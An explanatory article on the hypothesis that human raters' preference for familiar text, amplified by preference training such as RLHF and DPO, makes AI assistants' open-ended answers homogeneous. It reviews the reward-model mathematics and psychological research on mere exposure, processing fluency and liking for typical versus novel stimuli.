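# Typicality bias in human preference data as a source of homogenized outputs

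## What is the typicality-bias hypothesis?

The typicality-bias hypothesis is a proposed explanation of why AI assistants give such similar answers to open-ended requests. According to the hypothesis, this happens partly because the people who judge answers during training tend to choose the more familiar of two texts, and the assistant learns to produce what they choose. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the hypothesis and gives the example of a user who asks five times for a joke about coffee. Each time, the assistant explains that the coffee filed a police report "because it got mugged". In a blog post about the work, Zhang and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, from three rival companies, all telling that same joke.

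An assistant is built from a base model, a language model that has learned to predict text from a very large corpus but has had no training as an assistant. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, the base model also produces jokes about espresso, cold brew and a latte in therapy. Post-training, which covers all the steps that turn a base model into an assistant, narrows this range. Researchers call the result mode collapse, meaning that the model concentrates on a few responses where many would be acceptable. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew sixteen answers per prompt from the Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish the checkpoints from every stage of training. Over fifteen tasks, the effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished assistants. Some of that loss is welcome,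 since a model that stops giving wrong answers to a sum also becomes less varied, but the model doesn't need to lose acceptable alternatives such as the other coffee jokes.

### How a rater's choice becomes a training signal

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the base model to imitate example answers. They then collect preference data, which records which of two or more responses a person preferred, or the scores the person gave them. In the standard case, the SFT model writes two responses to a prompt and a human rater picks one. Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes interfaces on which raters mark how strongly they prefer a response on a five- or eight-point scale. Developers often reduce that mark to a win or loss before training. Lambert also stresses that the winning response need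 not be correct or good, only better than the one it was compared with. A rater who sees two stale coffee jokes and can't declare a tie must still pick one, and the data will record that win the same way it would record a win for a fresh joke.

Wins and losses are not yet scores. To get scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the two rewards:

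```
P(y1 beats y2) = exp(r(x, y1)) / [ exp(r(x, y1)) + exp(r(x, y2)) ]
```

The chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is 1 higher wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is 2 higher wins 88% of the time. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these chances.

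A reward model is a second network that learns to assign the rewards. Developers adjust it until its rewards make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The method does not model why a rater chose as they did. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that the single number represents whatever aspects of the responses the rater was using. If raters choose by length or familiarity, the reward model learns to score responses the same way, and the better it fits their choices, the more closely it does so.

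Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards, subject to a penalty for drifting away from its starting point:

```
maximize:  average reward  −  β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)
```

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model; it is zero when the two are identical. The weight β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. The best possible solution to this problem has a known form:

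```
trained probability of y  ∝  starting probability of y × exp( r(x, y) / β )
```

If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 7.4 when β is 0.5, so a weak penalty turns a modest lead in reward into a large lead in probability.

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the last formula to express the reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model, plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, the constant cancels, and the developer can train the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen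 response relative to the rejected one. DPO makes the same assumption about raters, and a systematic bias in their choices reaches the assistant with either method.

### Three meanings of "typical"

Psychologists usually use "typicality" to mean closeness to the prototype of a category. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested the idea that the members people consider most prototypical share the most attributes with other members and the fewest with other categories. They found strong correlations between prototype ratings and the attributes that people listed. *Natural categories*, a study of Princeton undergraduates, gives the example of furniture. A chair is highly typical furniture and a cucumber is not furniture, but the students disagreed with each other about bookends, and often with their own answers from an earlier session. By this definition, a typical coffee joke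 would be something like a question, an answer and a pun on a coffee word, whatever the exact wording.

In studies of language models, typicality means the probability of a text under a base model. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability based on the tokens before it. Suppose a model reads "The coffee was hot" and gives the four words probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −1.6, −2.3, −0.7 and −2.3, which add up to −6.9. Dividing by four gives a per-token log-likelihood of −1.7. If the sentence instead ends in "furious", to which the model gives a probability of only 0.0001, the sum drops to −13.8 and the per-token log-likelihood to −3.5. Values closer to zero indicate more predictable text. Some studies instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the same average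 with its sign reversed. It is about 5.6 for the first sentence and 32 for the second.

In information theory, the "typical set" consists of sequences whose average log-likelihood is close to what the source produces on average. A long sequence from the source will almost certainly be in this set, but the most probable sequence may not be. Suppose a coin that lands heads four times in five is tossed twenty times. The most probable sequence is twenty heads, with a chance of about 1.2%. Any particular sequence of sixteen heads and four tails is 256 times less probable, but there are 4,845 such sequences, and together they come up about 22% of the time. These sequences are in the typical set, while twenty heads is outside it because its average log-likelihood is too high.

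Text can be typical of human writing and still be much less probable than the text to which a language model assigns the highest probability. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) reports that the words people write tend to carry about as much information as would be expected under a language model at that point in the text, whereas several popular ways of generating text from a model produce much more probable strings.

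Zhang and colleagues use probability as what they call a tractable proxy for typicality. They reason that a base model has learned to give high likelihood to a huge body of text, so its scores capture what is typical. That is reasonable as a first approximation, but it leaves two gaps. First, probability belongs to an exact string of words, so two tellings of the same pun can differ in probability while being equally close to the prototype of a coffee joke. Second, a rater who likes text that sounds like ordinary human writing does not necessarily prefer more probable text. Evidence that raters prefer text that is typical in one sense therefore needs further argument before it supports a preference for text that is typical in another.

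### Three claims that can each fail

The hypothesis combines a statement about people, a statement about datasets and a statement about training:

1. People prefer typical text to less typical text of equal quality.
2. This preference appears in preference data, beyond what differences in quality explain.
3. Training on such data amplifies the preference until the model's outputs collapse.

To support the claim about people, Zhang and colleagues rely on older psychology research rather than an experiment of their own. They cite findings that people come to like what they have met before, judge easily processed material to be truer and better, and more readily accept information that fits what they already believe. Even if these findings are right, the claim may not hold for raters, who are often paid to compare two answers to somebody else's question using a page of instructions.

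Zhang and colleagues looked for typicality bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset that scores each response separately for correctness and helpfulness. When two responses were equally correct, the one to which the base model assigned a higher probability tended to score higher for helpfulness. But the more probable response may also be clearer or better organized, which a correctness score doesn't capture. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, and that the balance between human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown. Researchers can therefore test for typicality bias in the public datasets, but extending the claim to ChatGPT or Claude is an inference.

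How much training amplifies a typicality bias depends on the bias's strength relative to the KL penalty. A weak bias might make the coffee joke only slightly more common than it was in the base model. Conversely, the mathematics of amplification could be correct even if human raters had no meaningful bias, or if the bias in a given dataset came from AI judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of people.

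### The reward formula

Zhang and colleagues put the hypothesis into one line:

```
r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)
```

Here r(x, y) is the reward implied by the raters' choices, r_true is the true usefulness of the response for the task, and log π_ref(y | x) is the log-likelihood of the response under the base model. The typicality weight α measures how strongly raters favor probable text, and ε is noise. If α is zero, raters reward only usefulness. If α is positive, the more probable of two equally useful responses earns the higher reward.

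Suppose a rater finds the two coffee sentences equally useful and α is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration. The log-likelihoods differ by 6.9, so the rewards differ by 0.69, and under the Bradley–Terry model the rater prefers "hot" to "furious" two times in three. A reward model trained on thousands of such pairs would learn to treat the more typical word as better writing, even though the rater found it no more useful.

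The noise term in the formula depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two responses to the same prompt; the randomness in raters' choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model. The formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response, which tends to favor shorter responses. At −1.7 per token, a 200-token response totals −340 and a 100-token response totals −170, so with α at 0.1 the shorter one would win practically every time. Real raters do not behave this way, and Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases in preference data. When Zhang and colleagues estimate α from HelpSteer, they avoid this problem by using the per-token average, but that is a different quantity from the one in the formula. They also use the symbol π_ref for both the base model used to measure typicality and the starting model in the KL penalty. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues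 describe, the starting model is the SFT model, whose outputs may already have narrowed.

The estimate of α also depends on r_true, which nobody observes directly. If raters have good reason to value a quality that the researcher fails to measure, and that quality correlates with probability, its effect will be included in the estimate of α. So although the formula defines a bias clearly, a measured α does not by itself show that raters are biased.

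### What the hypothesis blames

Most earlier explanations of mode collapse, many of which Karouzos and colleagues list, blame the training procedure. Training with a KL penalty can amplify the majority's preference. A single reward function cannot represent people who want different things, and can make the majority's taste almost completely dominant. DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses too much. These explanations imply that raters' choices are more varied than the assistant's outputs. If 60% of raters prefer the police-report joke and 40% prefer the one about the latte, a better algorithm would keep producing both.

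Zhang and colleagues hold that the preference data would push the assistant toward similar outputs even with an ideal algorithm. A perfect reward model would reproduce the raters' choices exactly, including their preference for familiar text, and a perfect optimizer would then maximize that reward. Fixing the problem would therefore require changing the data or correcting for the bias.

Not every effect of training data supports the typicality-bias hypothesis. Karouzos and colleagues found that the stage at which Olmo 3 models lose variety depends on what the training data contains. The largest loss came when one line of models learned to imitate the answers of just two other models, which is a flaw in the data unrelated to raters' preference for familiar answers.

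Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim for the hypothesis in some places than in others. The abstract of their 2025 paper gives typicality bias "a central role in mode collapse", and the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) version of *Verbalized Sampling* kept that wording. Elsewhere, the 2025 paper describes the bias as one pervasive cause, which makes the algorithmic causes worse. This weaker claim is much easier to defend, but the stronger one is spreading. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), which studies why models keep giving their characters the same names, credits the work with identifying "a root cause of mode collapse".

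## Why does familiar text feel better?

The claim that people prefer typical text draws on two lines of psychological research. Studies of the mere exposure effect found that people like a thing more after repeated exposure, even when nothing pleasant came with it. Studies of processing fluency, the ease of taking in a stimulus and the feeling that goes with it, offer an explanation. Most of these experiments used invented words, photographs of strangers or shapes on a screen, and few used anything as long as a paragraph.

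### Liking what one has met before

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites, such as "possible" and "impossible", and asked which word had the more favorable meaning. In all but 28 pairs, the word that most students chose was also the more common one in print. But this correlation doesn't show whether people like words because they are common or use them more because they like them. In Zajonc's example, growers may plant many roses because people like them, or people may like roses because they see so many. The same ambiguity arises when ratings rise with a text's probability under a language model.

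Zajonc ran experiments in which he controlled how often people saw each item. In one, 72 people came in one at a time, supposedly to practice pronouncing foreign words. The experimenter showed each person invented seven-letter words on cards, for about two seconds per card, and read them aloud for the person to repeat. Two words appeared 25 times, two appeared ten times, and others appeared five times, twice or once. Zajonc rotated the words across participants so that a nice-sounding word could not produce the result. He then said the words were Turkish adjectives and asked participants to guess how good or bad each one's meaning was, from 0 for bad to 6 for good. Words that a participant had never seen averaged 2.56, and words seen 25 times averaged 3.61. All twelve words got better ratings from the people who had seen them more often.

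Repeating a word aloud also makes it easier to pronounce, which might have explained the result. Zajonc ran the experiment again with made-up Chinese-like characters that participants only looked at, and the average rating rose from 2.67 to 3.78. When participants saw yearbook photographs of male students and rated how much they might like each man, the average rose from 2.79 to 3.61, although three of the twelve faces did not show the effect. So 25 exposures raised a stimulus's rating by about one point on a seven-point scale, from slightly unfavorable to slightly favorable.

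Liking rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to ten adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000. This explains why Amster and Glasman found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. Ten more exposures to a word already seen 1,000 times add about 0.01 on the natural logarithmic scale, compared with 2.3 for going from one exposure to ten. Raters have seen nearly every word in an AI response very often, so seeing it once more should change almost nothing. Differences that build up over a lifetime can still matter, because the gap between a phrase seen 1,000 times and one seen ten times is as large on this scale as the gap between a word seen 100 times and one seen once.

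Zajonc also describes an experiment by Becknell, Wilson and Baird that comes closer to the format of preference data. They showed women slides of nonsense syllables, some more often than others, mixed in with landscapes and advertisements. The women then chose between boxes of nylon stockings with the syllables as brand names, and tended to pick the brand whose syllable they had seen more often.

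Later researchers have repeated the basic finding many times and found limits. In 2017, a team pooled 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking typically rises with repetition, flattens and then falls. The pattern appeared for visual stimuli of all kinds but not for sounds. Awareness may matter too. Bornstein and D'Agostino (1992), in *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect*, cite an earlier meta-analysis by Bornstein in which stimuli that people perceived without awareness produced substantially larger effects than stimuli they consciously saw. That would weaken the typicality-bias hypothesis, since raters read with full awareness. But Fox and Burns, in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, ran three experiments with stimuli that participants did not recognize and found no exposure effect, so the research on awareness is a weak basis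 for predictions in either direction.

### From ease to judgment

Zajonc proposed that people and animals are wary of anything new, and that this wariness fades when no harm follows. He measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, in fourteen people. It jumped when an invented word first appeared, and the jumps shrank with each repetition, leveling off after seven or eight.

Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, proposed a broader account, in which repetition is one of many things that make a stimulus easier to process. It has four parts:

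1. Some things are easier to take in than others. This can come from the thing itself, as with symmetry or strong contrast, or from the person's history with it or with things like it.
2. Ease feels good.
3. People treat that good feeling as their reaction to the thing and judge the thing more favorably.
4. The effect is strongest when the ease comes as a surprise and its source is unknown. It disappears when people attribute the feeling to something irrelevant.

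Reber and colleagues cite an experiment by Winkielman and Cacioppo, who recorded participants' facial muscle activity, as evidence that easy processing feels good. Stimuli that were easier to process produced more activity in the smiling muscle within three seconds, before participants gave any rating. Activity in the frowning muscle did not differ.

A second experiment, by Winkielman and Fazendeiro, tested whether people judge by the feeling or by the ease itself. Participants saw pictures of common objects, some after a related word ("key" before a lock) and some after an unrelated word ("snow" before a desk), and they liked the pictures more after a related word. The experimenters also played ambiguous background music. They told some participants that the music might influence how easily things came to mind, and these people still preferred the pictures that followed a related word. They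 told others that the music might influence their feelings, and the preference disappeared. People apparently relied on the pleasant feeling until they had another explanation for it.

A rater has usually never seen the response being judged, so typicality bias requires a preference for new text that resembles familiar text. In 1968, Zajonc left open whether liking extends to new items in this way. Reber and colleagues review later work by Gordon and Holyoak, who showed people strings of letters that followed hidden letter-order rules. People then liked new strings that followed the rules more than new strings that broke them. This is probably the laboratory finding closest to typicality bias, because the probability a base model assigns to a string also reflects how well the string follows patterns in earlier text. The effect may be fragile, though, since Newell and Bright repeated the experiment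 and found it only when the learning and testing conditions were the same.

### When ease stops helping

Surprise matters because people don't notice ease that they expected. Reber and colleagues give the example of meeting your dentist, which produces a strong sense of familiarity in an airport but not in the dental office. A rater who has just read a request for a coffee joke presumably expects something easy, so a stock joke should bring little extra pleasure, while an unusually clear explanation of tax law should bring more.

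People also discount the feeling when they can trace it to an irrelevant cause, such as obvious repetition. Van den Bergh and Vrana found that liking rose over the first nine exposures. After 27 exposures, it still increased if the repetition was hard to notice but decreased if the repetition was obvious. But when a response is easy to read because its wording is familiar, the ease comes from the response itself, so a rater has no obvious reason to discount it. Schwarz, one of the three proponents of the fluency account, conjectured that people keep using ease that comes from an object's own features, such as symmetry or closeness to a prototype, even when they expect that ease. Nobody had tested this conjecture as of 2004.

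Ease of processing can also make a stimulus less appealing. Reber and colleagues imagine a person who repeatedly sees a blurred photograph of a rotting carcass. Each time, the picture becomes easier to make out, which is pleasant in itself, but its unpleasant content also becomes clearer. Similarly, a rater who easily understands a bad joke will also easily see that it is bad. Fluency should therefore matter most between responses of similar quality, which is also where Zhang and colleagues expect typicality to act as a tiebreaker.

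Zajonc's later review, *Mere Exposure* (2001), describes the mere-exposure effect as robust and argues that neither recognition memory nor perceptual fluency can explain it. He suggested that the effect might be a form of conditioning, in which the absence of anything unpleasant serves as the reward. If he was right, his findings support a liking for things that people have safely met before, and the typicality-bias hypothesis needs other experiments to show that people prefer new but predictable text.

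### Belief and plain wording

Repetition affects belief as well as liking. In the first experiment on this, in 1977, participants rated the truth of trivia statements on three occasions two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated each time and others were new. Participants came to rate the repeated statements as truer than the new ones, and the increase was about the same for true and false statements. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and most attribute it to fluency.

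*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies of the illusory truth effect. Statements' truth ratings rose by 0.39 standard deviations from the first encounter to the second, and repeated statements were rated 0.50 standard deviations higher than new ones, which psychologists consider a medium-sized effect. Both figures may be too high if journals favored positive results. Concern about such bias was one reason for a newer meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), which covers 182 studies and 31,184 participants.

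The truth effect, people's tendency to judge repeated statements as truer, complicates the test that Zhang and colleagues ran on HelpSteer, where they compared pairs of responses with equal correctness scores. If familiarity also raises correctness scores, the more familiar response in such a pair is on average slightly less correct than the other. Its lead in helpfulness would then understate the raters' preference for familiar text, and the estimate of the typicality weight α would be too low. Unmeasured quality would have the opposite effect, making the estimate too high. The size of either distortion is unknown, and most studies of the truth effect repeated statements word for word, which raters seldom encounter.

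The experiments closest to rating work are in Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006). He polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He then tested whether complicated language has that effect.

In his first experiment, Oppenheimer took excerpts of 138 to 253 words from six application essays for graduate study in English literature. He made a highly complex version of each by replacing every noun, verb and adjective with its longest thesaurus entry, and a moderately complex version by replacing every third one. Seventy-one students each read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence in the decision. He combined the two answers into a score from −7 to 7. The original essays averaged 0.67, the moderately complex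 ones −0.17 and the highly complex ones −2.1. Students also found the complex versions harder to understand, and this difficulty statistically accounted for much of the drop.

Replacing words by rule can also make a text worse, since the longest synonym is often the wrong word. Oppenheimer addressed this in his third experiment by choosing, from 25 sociology dissertation abstracts, the one with the highest share of long words and replacing those words with shorter ones. Careless substitution should have hurt this version too, but readers rated its author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7, compared with 4.26 for the original. In the second experiment, students read one of two translations of a paragraph by Descartes, and those who read the simpler one rated the author as more intelligent. Simpler wording raised the rating by 0.7 to 0.9 points, while knowing that the author was Descartes raised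 it by 1.6 to 1.8.

The statistical evidence is weaker than Oppenheimer suggests. He reports the effect of complexity in the first experiment as significant at the 5% level, but his test statistic (F = 2.46, with 2 and 70 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. The statistics reported for the second and third experiments give p-values of about 0.06 and 0.05. These results are borderline, and each experiment had 39 to 85 students. But all three results point in the same direction, which makes the finding more credible than any one of them would alone.

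Two further experiments fit the fluency account. Readers rated authors as less intelligent when the text was in a hard-to-read font. But when the difficulty had an obvious and irrelevant cause, readers overcorrected and rated the authors as more intelligent.

Simple wording isn't always typical, though. "The coffee was furious" uses short, common words that a reader takes in at once, yet it is far less probable than "The coffee was hot". Oppenheimer's results support a preference for plain words over needlessly difficult ones, but they give little reason to expect that a rater will prefer a predictable joke to an unexpected one in equally plain language.

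### From the laboratory to rating work

None of the experiments above used AI responses, and the participants were mostly students rather than paid raters. Some features of rating work should strengthen a preference for familiar text, and others should weaken it.

Time pressure should strengthen the preference for familiar text. Raters paid per item earn more by deciding quickly, and quick decisions depend more on first impressions. Reber and Schwarz showed people circles that contrasted more or less strongly with the background. At short viewing times people found the high-contrast circles prettier, but after ten seconds contrast made no difference, presumably because by then every circle was easy to see. Awkward wording may take extra effort for as long as a person reads, so with text the effect could last longer than ten seconds. Still, a rater with time to think about two answers can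 judge them on more than how easily they read.

Length has two opposite effects on how much fluency influences a rater. An AI response can run to several hundred words, while the texts in Oppenheimer's first three experiments had between 82 and 253. A longer response gives a careful reader more content to judge, which should weaken the influence of fluency. It also takes more effort to read carefully, so a rater in a hurry may skim both responses and choose the one that is easier to read.

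Side-by-side comparison should strengthen the preference for familiar text. People show a larger truth effect when they judge a mix of repeated and new claims than when they judge only repeated ones, which suggests that they respond to the contrast between material that is easier and harder to process. Raters who compare two responses see this contrast every time. If the interface doesn't allow ties, even a slight preference is recorded as a win.

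Oppenheimer's third experiment gives a rough estimate of how often readers would prefer simpler text. Ratings of the simpler and original versions differed by 0.44 standard deviations. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a random reader of the simpler version would rate it above a random reader's rating of the original about 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 62% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of 0.5. This estimate is high for AI responses, because Oppenheimer chose the abstract with the most long words, and two responses from the same model will usually differ much less in difficulty.

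Rating instructions should weaken the preference for familiar text because they direct attention to particular qualities, such as whether an answer is correct, whereas Zajonc's participants guessed a meaning or said how much they might like a face with almost nothing to go on but a feeling. Reber and colleagues' theory concerns aesthetic pleasure, which arises without reasoning, and they separate it from judgments of aesthetic value, which often involve a lot of reasoning. But the truth effect shows that familiarity still influences answers to a specific question when people cannot easily check them. Raters comparing coffee jokes have nothing to check, and guidelines can give them little instruction beyond picking the better joke.

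Laboratory participants and preference raters both have little at stake. Oppenheimer's students were not really admitting anyone to graduate school, and a rater doesn't have to rely on the answer to somebody else's question. Someone who needs tax advice has a reason to look past smooth wording. Raters can also face a pressure that laboratory participants don't, because an employer may check their choices against those of other raters. The conventional response is then the safer choice, even for a rater who prefers the stranger one.

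Raters and users also see different amounts of repetition. Liking tends to fall once repetition becomes obvious, which happens quickly for a user who asks for five coffee jokes and gets the same one each time. A rater who judges one pair of coffee jokes and then moves on to a question about tax law may never notice the repetition. If so, preference data would reflect the appeal of familiar text but not how tiresome it becomes when repeated. This is an inference from experiments with simple stimuli, and it would not hold for raters who spend weeks reading responses from a few similar models and learn to recognize their recurring patterns.

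An experiment could separate these influences. Researchers would take AI responses, rewrite each in more and less predictable wording while keeping the content fixed, and ask paid raters to choose between the versions under their usual instructions. They could then vary the time allowed, the method of payment and whether raters see the versions together or separately. They would need to match the versions for reading difficulty to avoid confusing predictability with plainness. They would also need to rewrite in both directions, as Oppenheimer did, so that clumsy editing alone could not produce the preference.

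## Do people prefer the typical or the slightly new?

People have reasons to like text that is familiar and easy to process, but those reasons don't determine how much familiarity they like best. Some psychologists who study taste hold that people like a thing more the closer it is to the prototype of its category. Others hold that people like somewhat new things most, and like very familiar or very strange things less. The typicality-bias hypothesis holds only if liking rises with typicality, at least across the kind of text raters see.

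### The appeal of the prototype

In 1979, Whitfield and Slatter reported that people choosing furniture favored good examples of a style. Martindale and Moore found a similar preference for typical colors in 1988. They suggested that a prototype gives pleasure because it activates a person's mental representation of the category most strongly. In the best-known case, people tend to find a blend of many faces more attractive than most of the original faces.

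*Prototypes Are Attractive Because They Are Easy on the Mind* (Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues, 2006) notes that people prefer typical dogs, fish, cars and watches as well as average faces, and proposes that people like prototypes because they are easy to process. Biologists often explain the preference for average faces as a way of choosing healthy mates, but that doesn't explain the preference for typical objects and other animals.

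To test this, they showed 68 students patterns of eight dots. Each pattern was a distorted copy of one of two hidden prototypes, which were themselves random arrangements of dots on a grid. In the mildest distortions most dots stayed where they were, and in the strongest every dot moved. The students studied 80 examples to learn the two families of patterns, then rated the attractiveness of 120 new patterns on a ten-point scale. Finally, they sorted the same 120 patterns into the two families as fast as they could, and the experimenters used the sorting time to measure fluency.

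Students rated patterns closer to their prototype as more attractive and sorted them faster. The correlation between distortion and average attractiveness was −0.37, and it shrank to −0.20 when Winkielman and colleagues held sorting time constant statistically. They repeated the experiment with 66 students and distorted versions of a square and a diamond, and found a correlation of −0.80, or −0.62 with sorting time held constant. These figures are based on averages over all the students, so any one student's ratings would follow distortion less closely.

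Ease of processing therefore explains only part of the appeal of prototypes. For the square, Winkielman and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a distorted version because it is a poor square. Similarly, a response that departs from the usual form of a recipe may just be a worse recipe. Vogel et al. (2020) mention another possible reason, that people recognize prototypes with more certainty than other members of a category and may find uncertainty unpleasant.

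A third experiment tested whether people feel something when they see a prototype or only judge it to be a good example. Twenty-one students looked at fifteen distortions of a dot pattern without seeing the pattern itself. When they then saw the pattern, their smiling muscle was more active than when they saw the prototype of a family of patterns they had not studied, and the difference appeared within the first second. The students also said they liked it more, though the reported statistic for liking corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. Patterns the students had seen once before had no reliable advantage over new ones.

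Like the experiment with rule-following letter strings, this one found that people like new things that resemble familiar ones. But the dot prototype was also new to participants, so it could not be stale in the way a stock coffee joke can be. The results for squares and diamonds partly address this worry, since everyone has seen thousands of these shapes and the preference was even stronger there.

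### Liking that peaks in the middle

In his 1971 book *Aesthetics and Psychobiology*, the psychologist Berlyne set out the best-known theory of why stale things lose their appeal. He argued that a stimulus's power to arouse depends on how new, complex or surprising it is. People are indifferent to a stimulus with almost no such power. As the power grows, they like the stimulus more, up to a moderately high point, after which liking falls back to indifference and then turns into dislike. Psychologists call this upside-down U the Wundt curve, after Wilhelm Wundt, who proposed the idea in 1874.

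Repetition moves a stimulus along the curve from the arousing end to the dull end. A strange piece of music starts out unpleasant, becomes enjoyable over several hearings and ends up boring. Liking rises and falls in the same way in the pooled studies of mere exposure. The curve also implies that the most typical member of a category should rarely be the best liked, because people have met things like it too often.

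A weakness of the theory is that Berlyne measured novelty by counting how many times a stimulus had appeared during the experiment. Giora, Fein and colleagues (2004) object in *Weapons of Mass Distraction* that participants already know a simple shape such as a cube, so the count misses most of their experience with it. This problem is easier to solve with language, because experimenters can start from phrases that every participant knows.

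### A twist on a familiar phrase

Giora and colleagues proposed that people take most pleasure in what they call an optimal innovation. It must prompt a new response that differs in kind from the usual one and also automatically bring the usual one to mind. "A peace of paper", for a worthless treaty, meets both conditions. "A single piece of paper" fails because it means the same as the familiar "a piece of paper", and "a pill of pepper" fails because it doesn't bring that phrase to mind.

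Their first experiment used thirty familiar expressions, each in four versions. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University each saw one version of every expression and rated its familiarity and then its pleasurability, both from 1 to 7. The participants were Hebrew speakers, so the English examples are illustrations of the four types of version. The reported ratings are averages over all thirty expressions.

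| Version | Example | Familiarity | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar phrase | body and soul | 6.79 | 3.79 |
| Slight variant | bodies and souls | 5.52 | 3.42 |
| Optimal innovation | body and sole | 4.04 | 5.31 |
| Pure innovation | Bobby and Saul | 2.02 | 2.56 |

Optimal innovations were rated the most pleasant, by about a point and a half. Pure innovations were rated lowest, so people did not enjoy novelty for its own sake. The ratings don't form a clean inverted U either. Berlyne's theory predicts that a small change to a worn-out phrase should make it more pleasant, but the slight variants, which added no new meaning, were rated a little less pleasant than the familiar phrases they came from.

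Different phrases might differ in other ways, so the next experiment kept the wording fixed. Forty students read sentences such as "You don't know your right from left?" followed by one of two continuations. One offered a dictionary, which fits the idiom's usual meaning of ignorance. The other offered a guide to Israel's political factions, which makes the reader take "right" and "left" politically. The same sentences scored 4.74 when the continuation gave them a new meaning and 3.47 when it kept the usual one.

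Another experiment bears directly on fluency. Thirty graduate students read the line about the political guide after one of three openings, and the computer timed how long they took:

- After the idiom, which they had to reinterpret, they took 2.89 seconds and rated the text 4.09 for pleasure.
- After a plain opening about wanting to understand Israeli politics, they took 2.51 seconds and rated it 2.77.
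- After an irrelevant opening about singing in the shower, they took 3.11 seconds and rated it 1.57.

People preferred the slower-to-read text to the plain version when the extra effort was rewarded. If ease were all that mattered, they would have preferred the plain version. They gave the lowest rating to text that was difficult without reward, and only this result is explained well by the fluency account, which holds that people like what is easy to process.

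The evidence on metaphors is less convincing. Giora and colleagues predicted that people would prefer a worn metaphor when the context made them read it literally. They found no reliable difference across twenty such metaphors until they limited the comparison to the ten most familiar. Pictures produced the same ranking as the phrase experiment. Students rated altered versions of well-known images, such as a peace dove with a wing shaped like a handshake, at 3.76, compared with 3.23 for the originals and 2.68 for versions that hid the source.

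*Computing the creativeness of amusing advertisements* (2014), a study of the humorous verses that once advertised Burma-Shave shaving cream, puts a similar idea in mathematical form. It models the pleasure of a text as surprise multiplied by the meaning that resolves the surprise, so a text with no surprise gives no pleasure, and neither does a surprising text that makes no sense. The surprise term comes from information theory, like the log-likelihoods in the studies of AI systems, but here a less probable text can score higher.

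### Why a study that measures only one is misleading

There is good evidence that people prefer typical things and good evidence that they prefer novel ones, and in 2003 Hekkert, Snelders and van Wieringen offered an explanation. In three studies of consumer products, people judged how typical, novel and attractive the designs were. Neither typicality nor novelty alone correlated significantly with attractiveness. When the researchers held either one constant, the other had a strong positive effect, and the two effects were about the same size. Typical products are seldom new, so each effect had hidden the other.

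Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that raising typicality by one standard deviation raises liking by 0.6 standard deviations when novelty stays the same, that novelty has an equal effect, and that the correlation between the two is −0.8. A study that measures only typicality would then find:

```
correlation of typicality with liking = 0.6 + (−0.8 × 0.6) = 0.12
```

The researcher would conclude that typicality hardly matters. If typicality mattered somewhat more than novelty in a given sample, the researcher would find a moderate preference for the typical in the same study and miss people's taste for novelty.

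Zhang and colleagues' analysis of HelpSteer includes the probability of a response but no separate measure of its novelty. Their typicality weight α therefore reflects the net effect of raters' preferences for typicality and novelty. It could be small because raters care little about either, or because they care about both and the two preferences offset each other. The net effect may be what matters for predicting the results of training, since a reward model learns from whatever the raters chose. But it is a poor guide to what raters would choose if offered responses that were conventional in form and fresh in content.

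Hekkert and his co-authors took the name of their principle, "most advanced, yet acceptable", from the industrial designer Raymond Loewy. Hekkert later listed it in *Design aesthetics* as one of four general principles of pleasure in design. A coffee joke could satisfy it by keeping the expected question-and-pun form but using a pun the reader hasn't heard. A base model's log-likelihood does not separate an unexpected pun from a broken joke, because both lower it.

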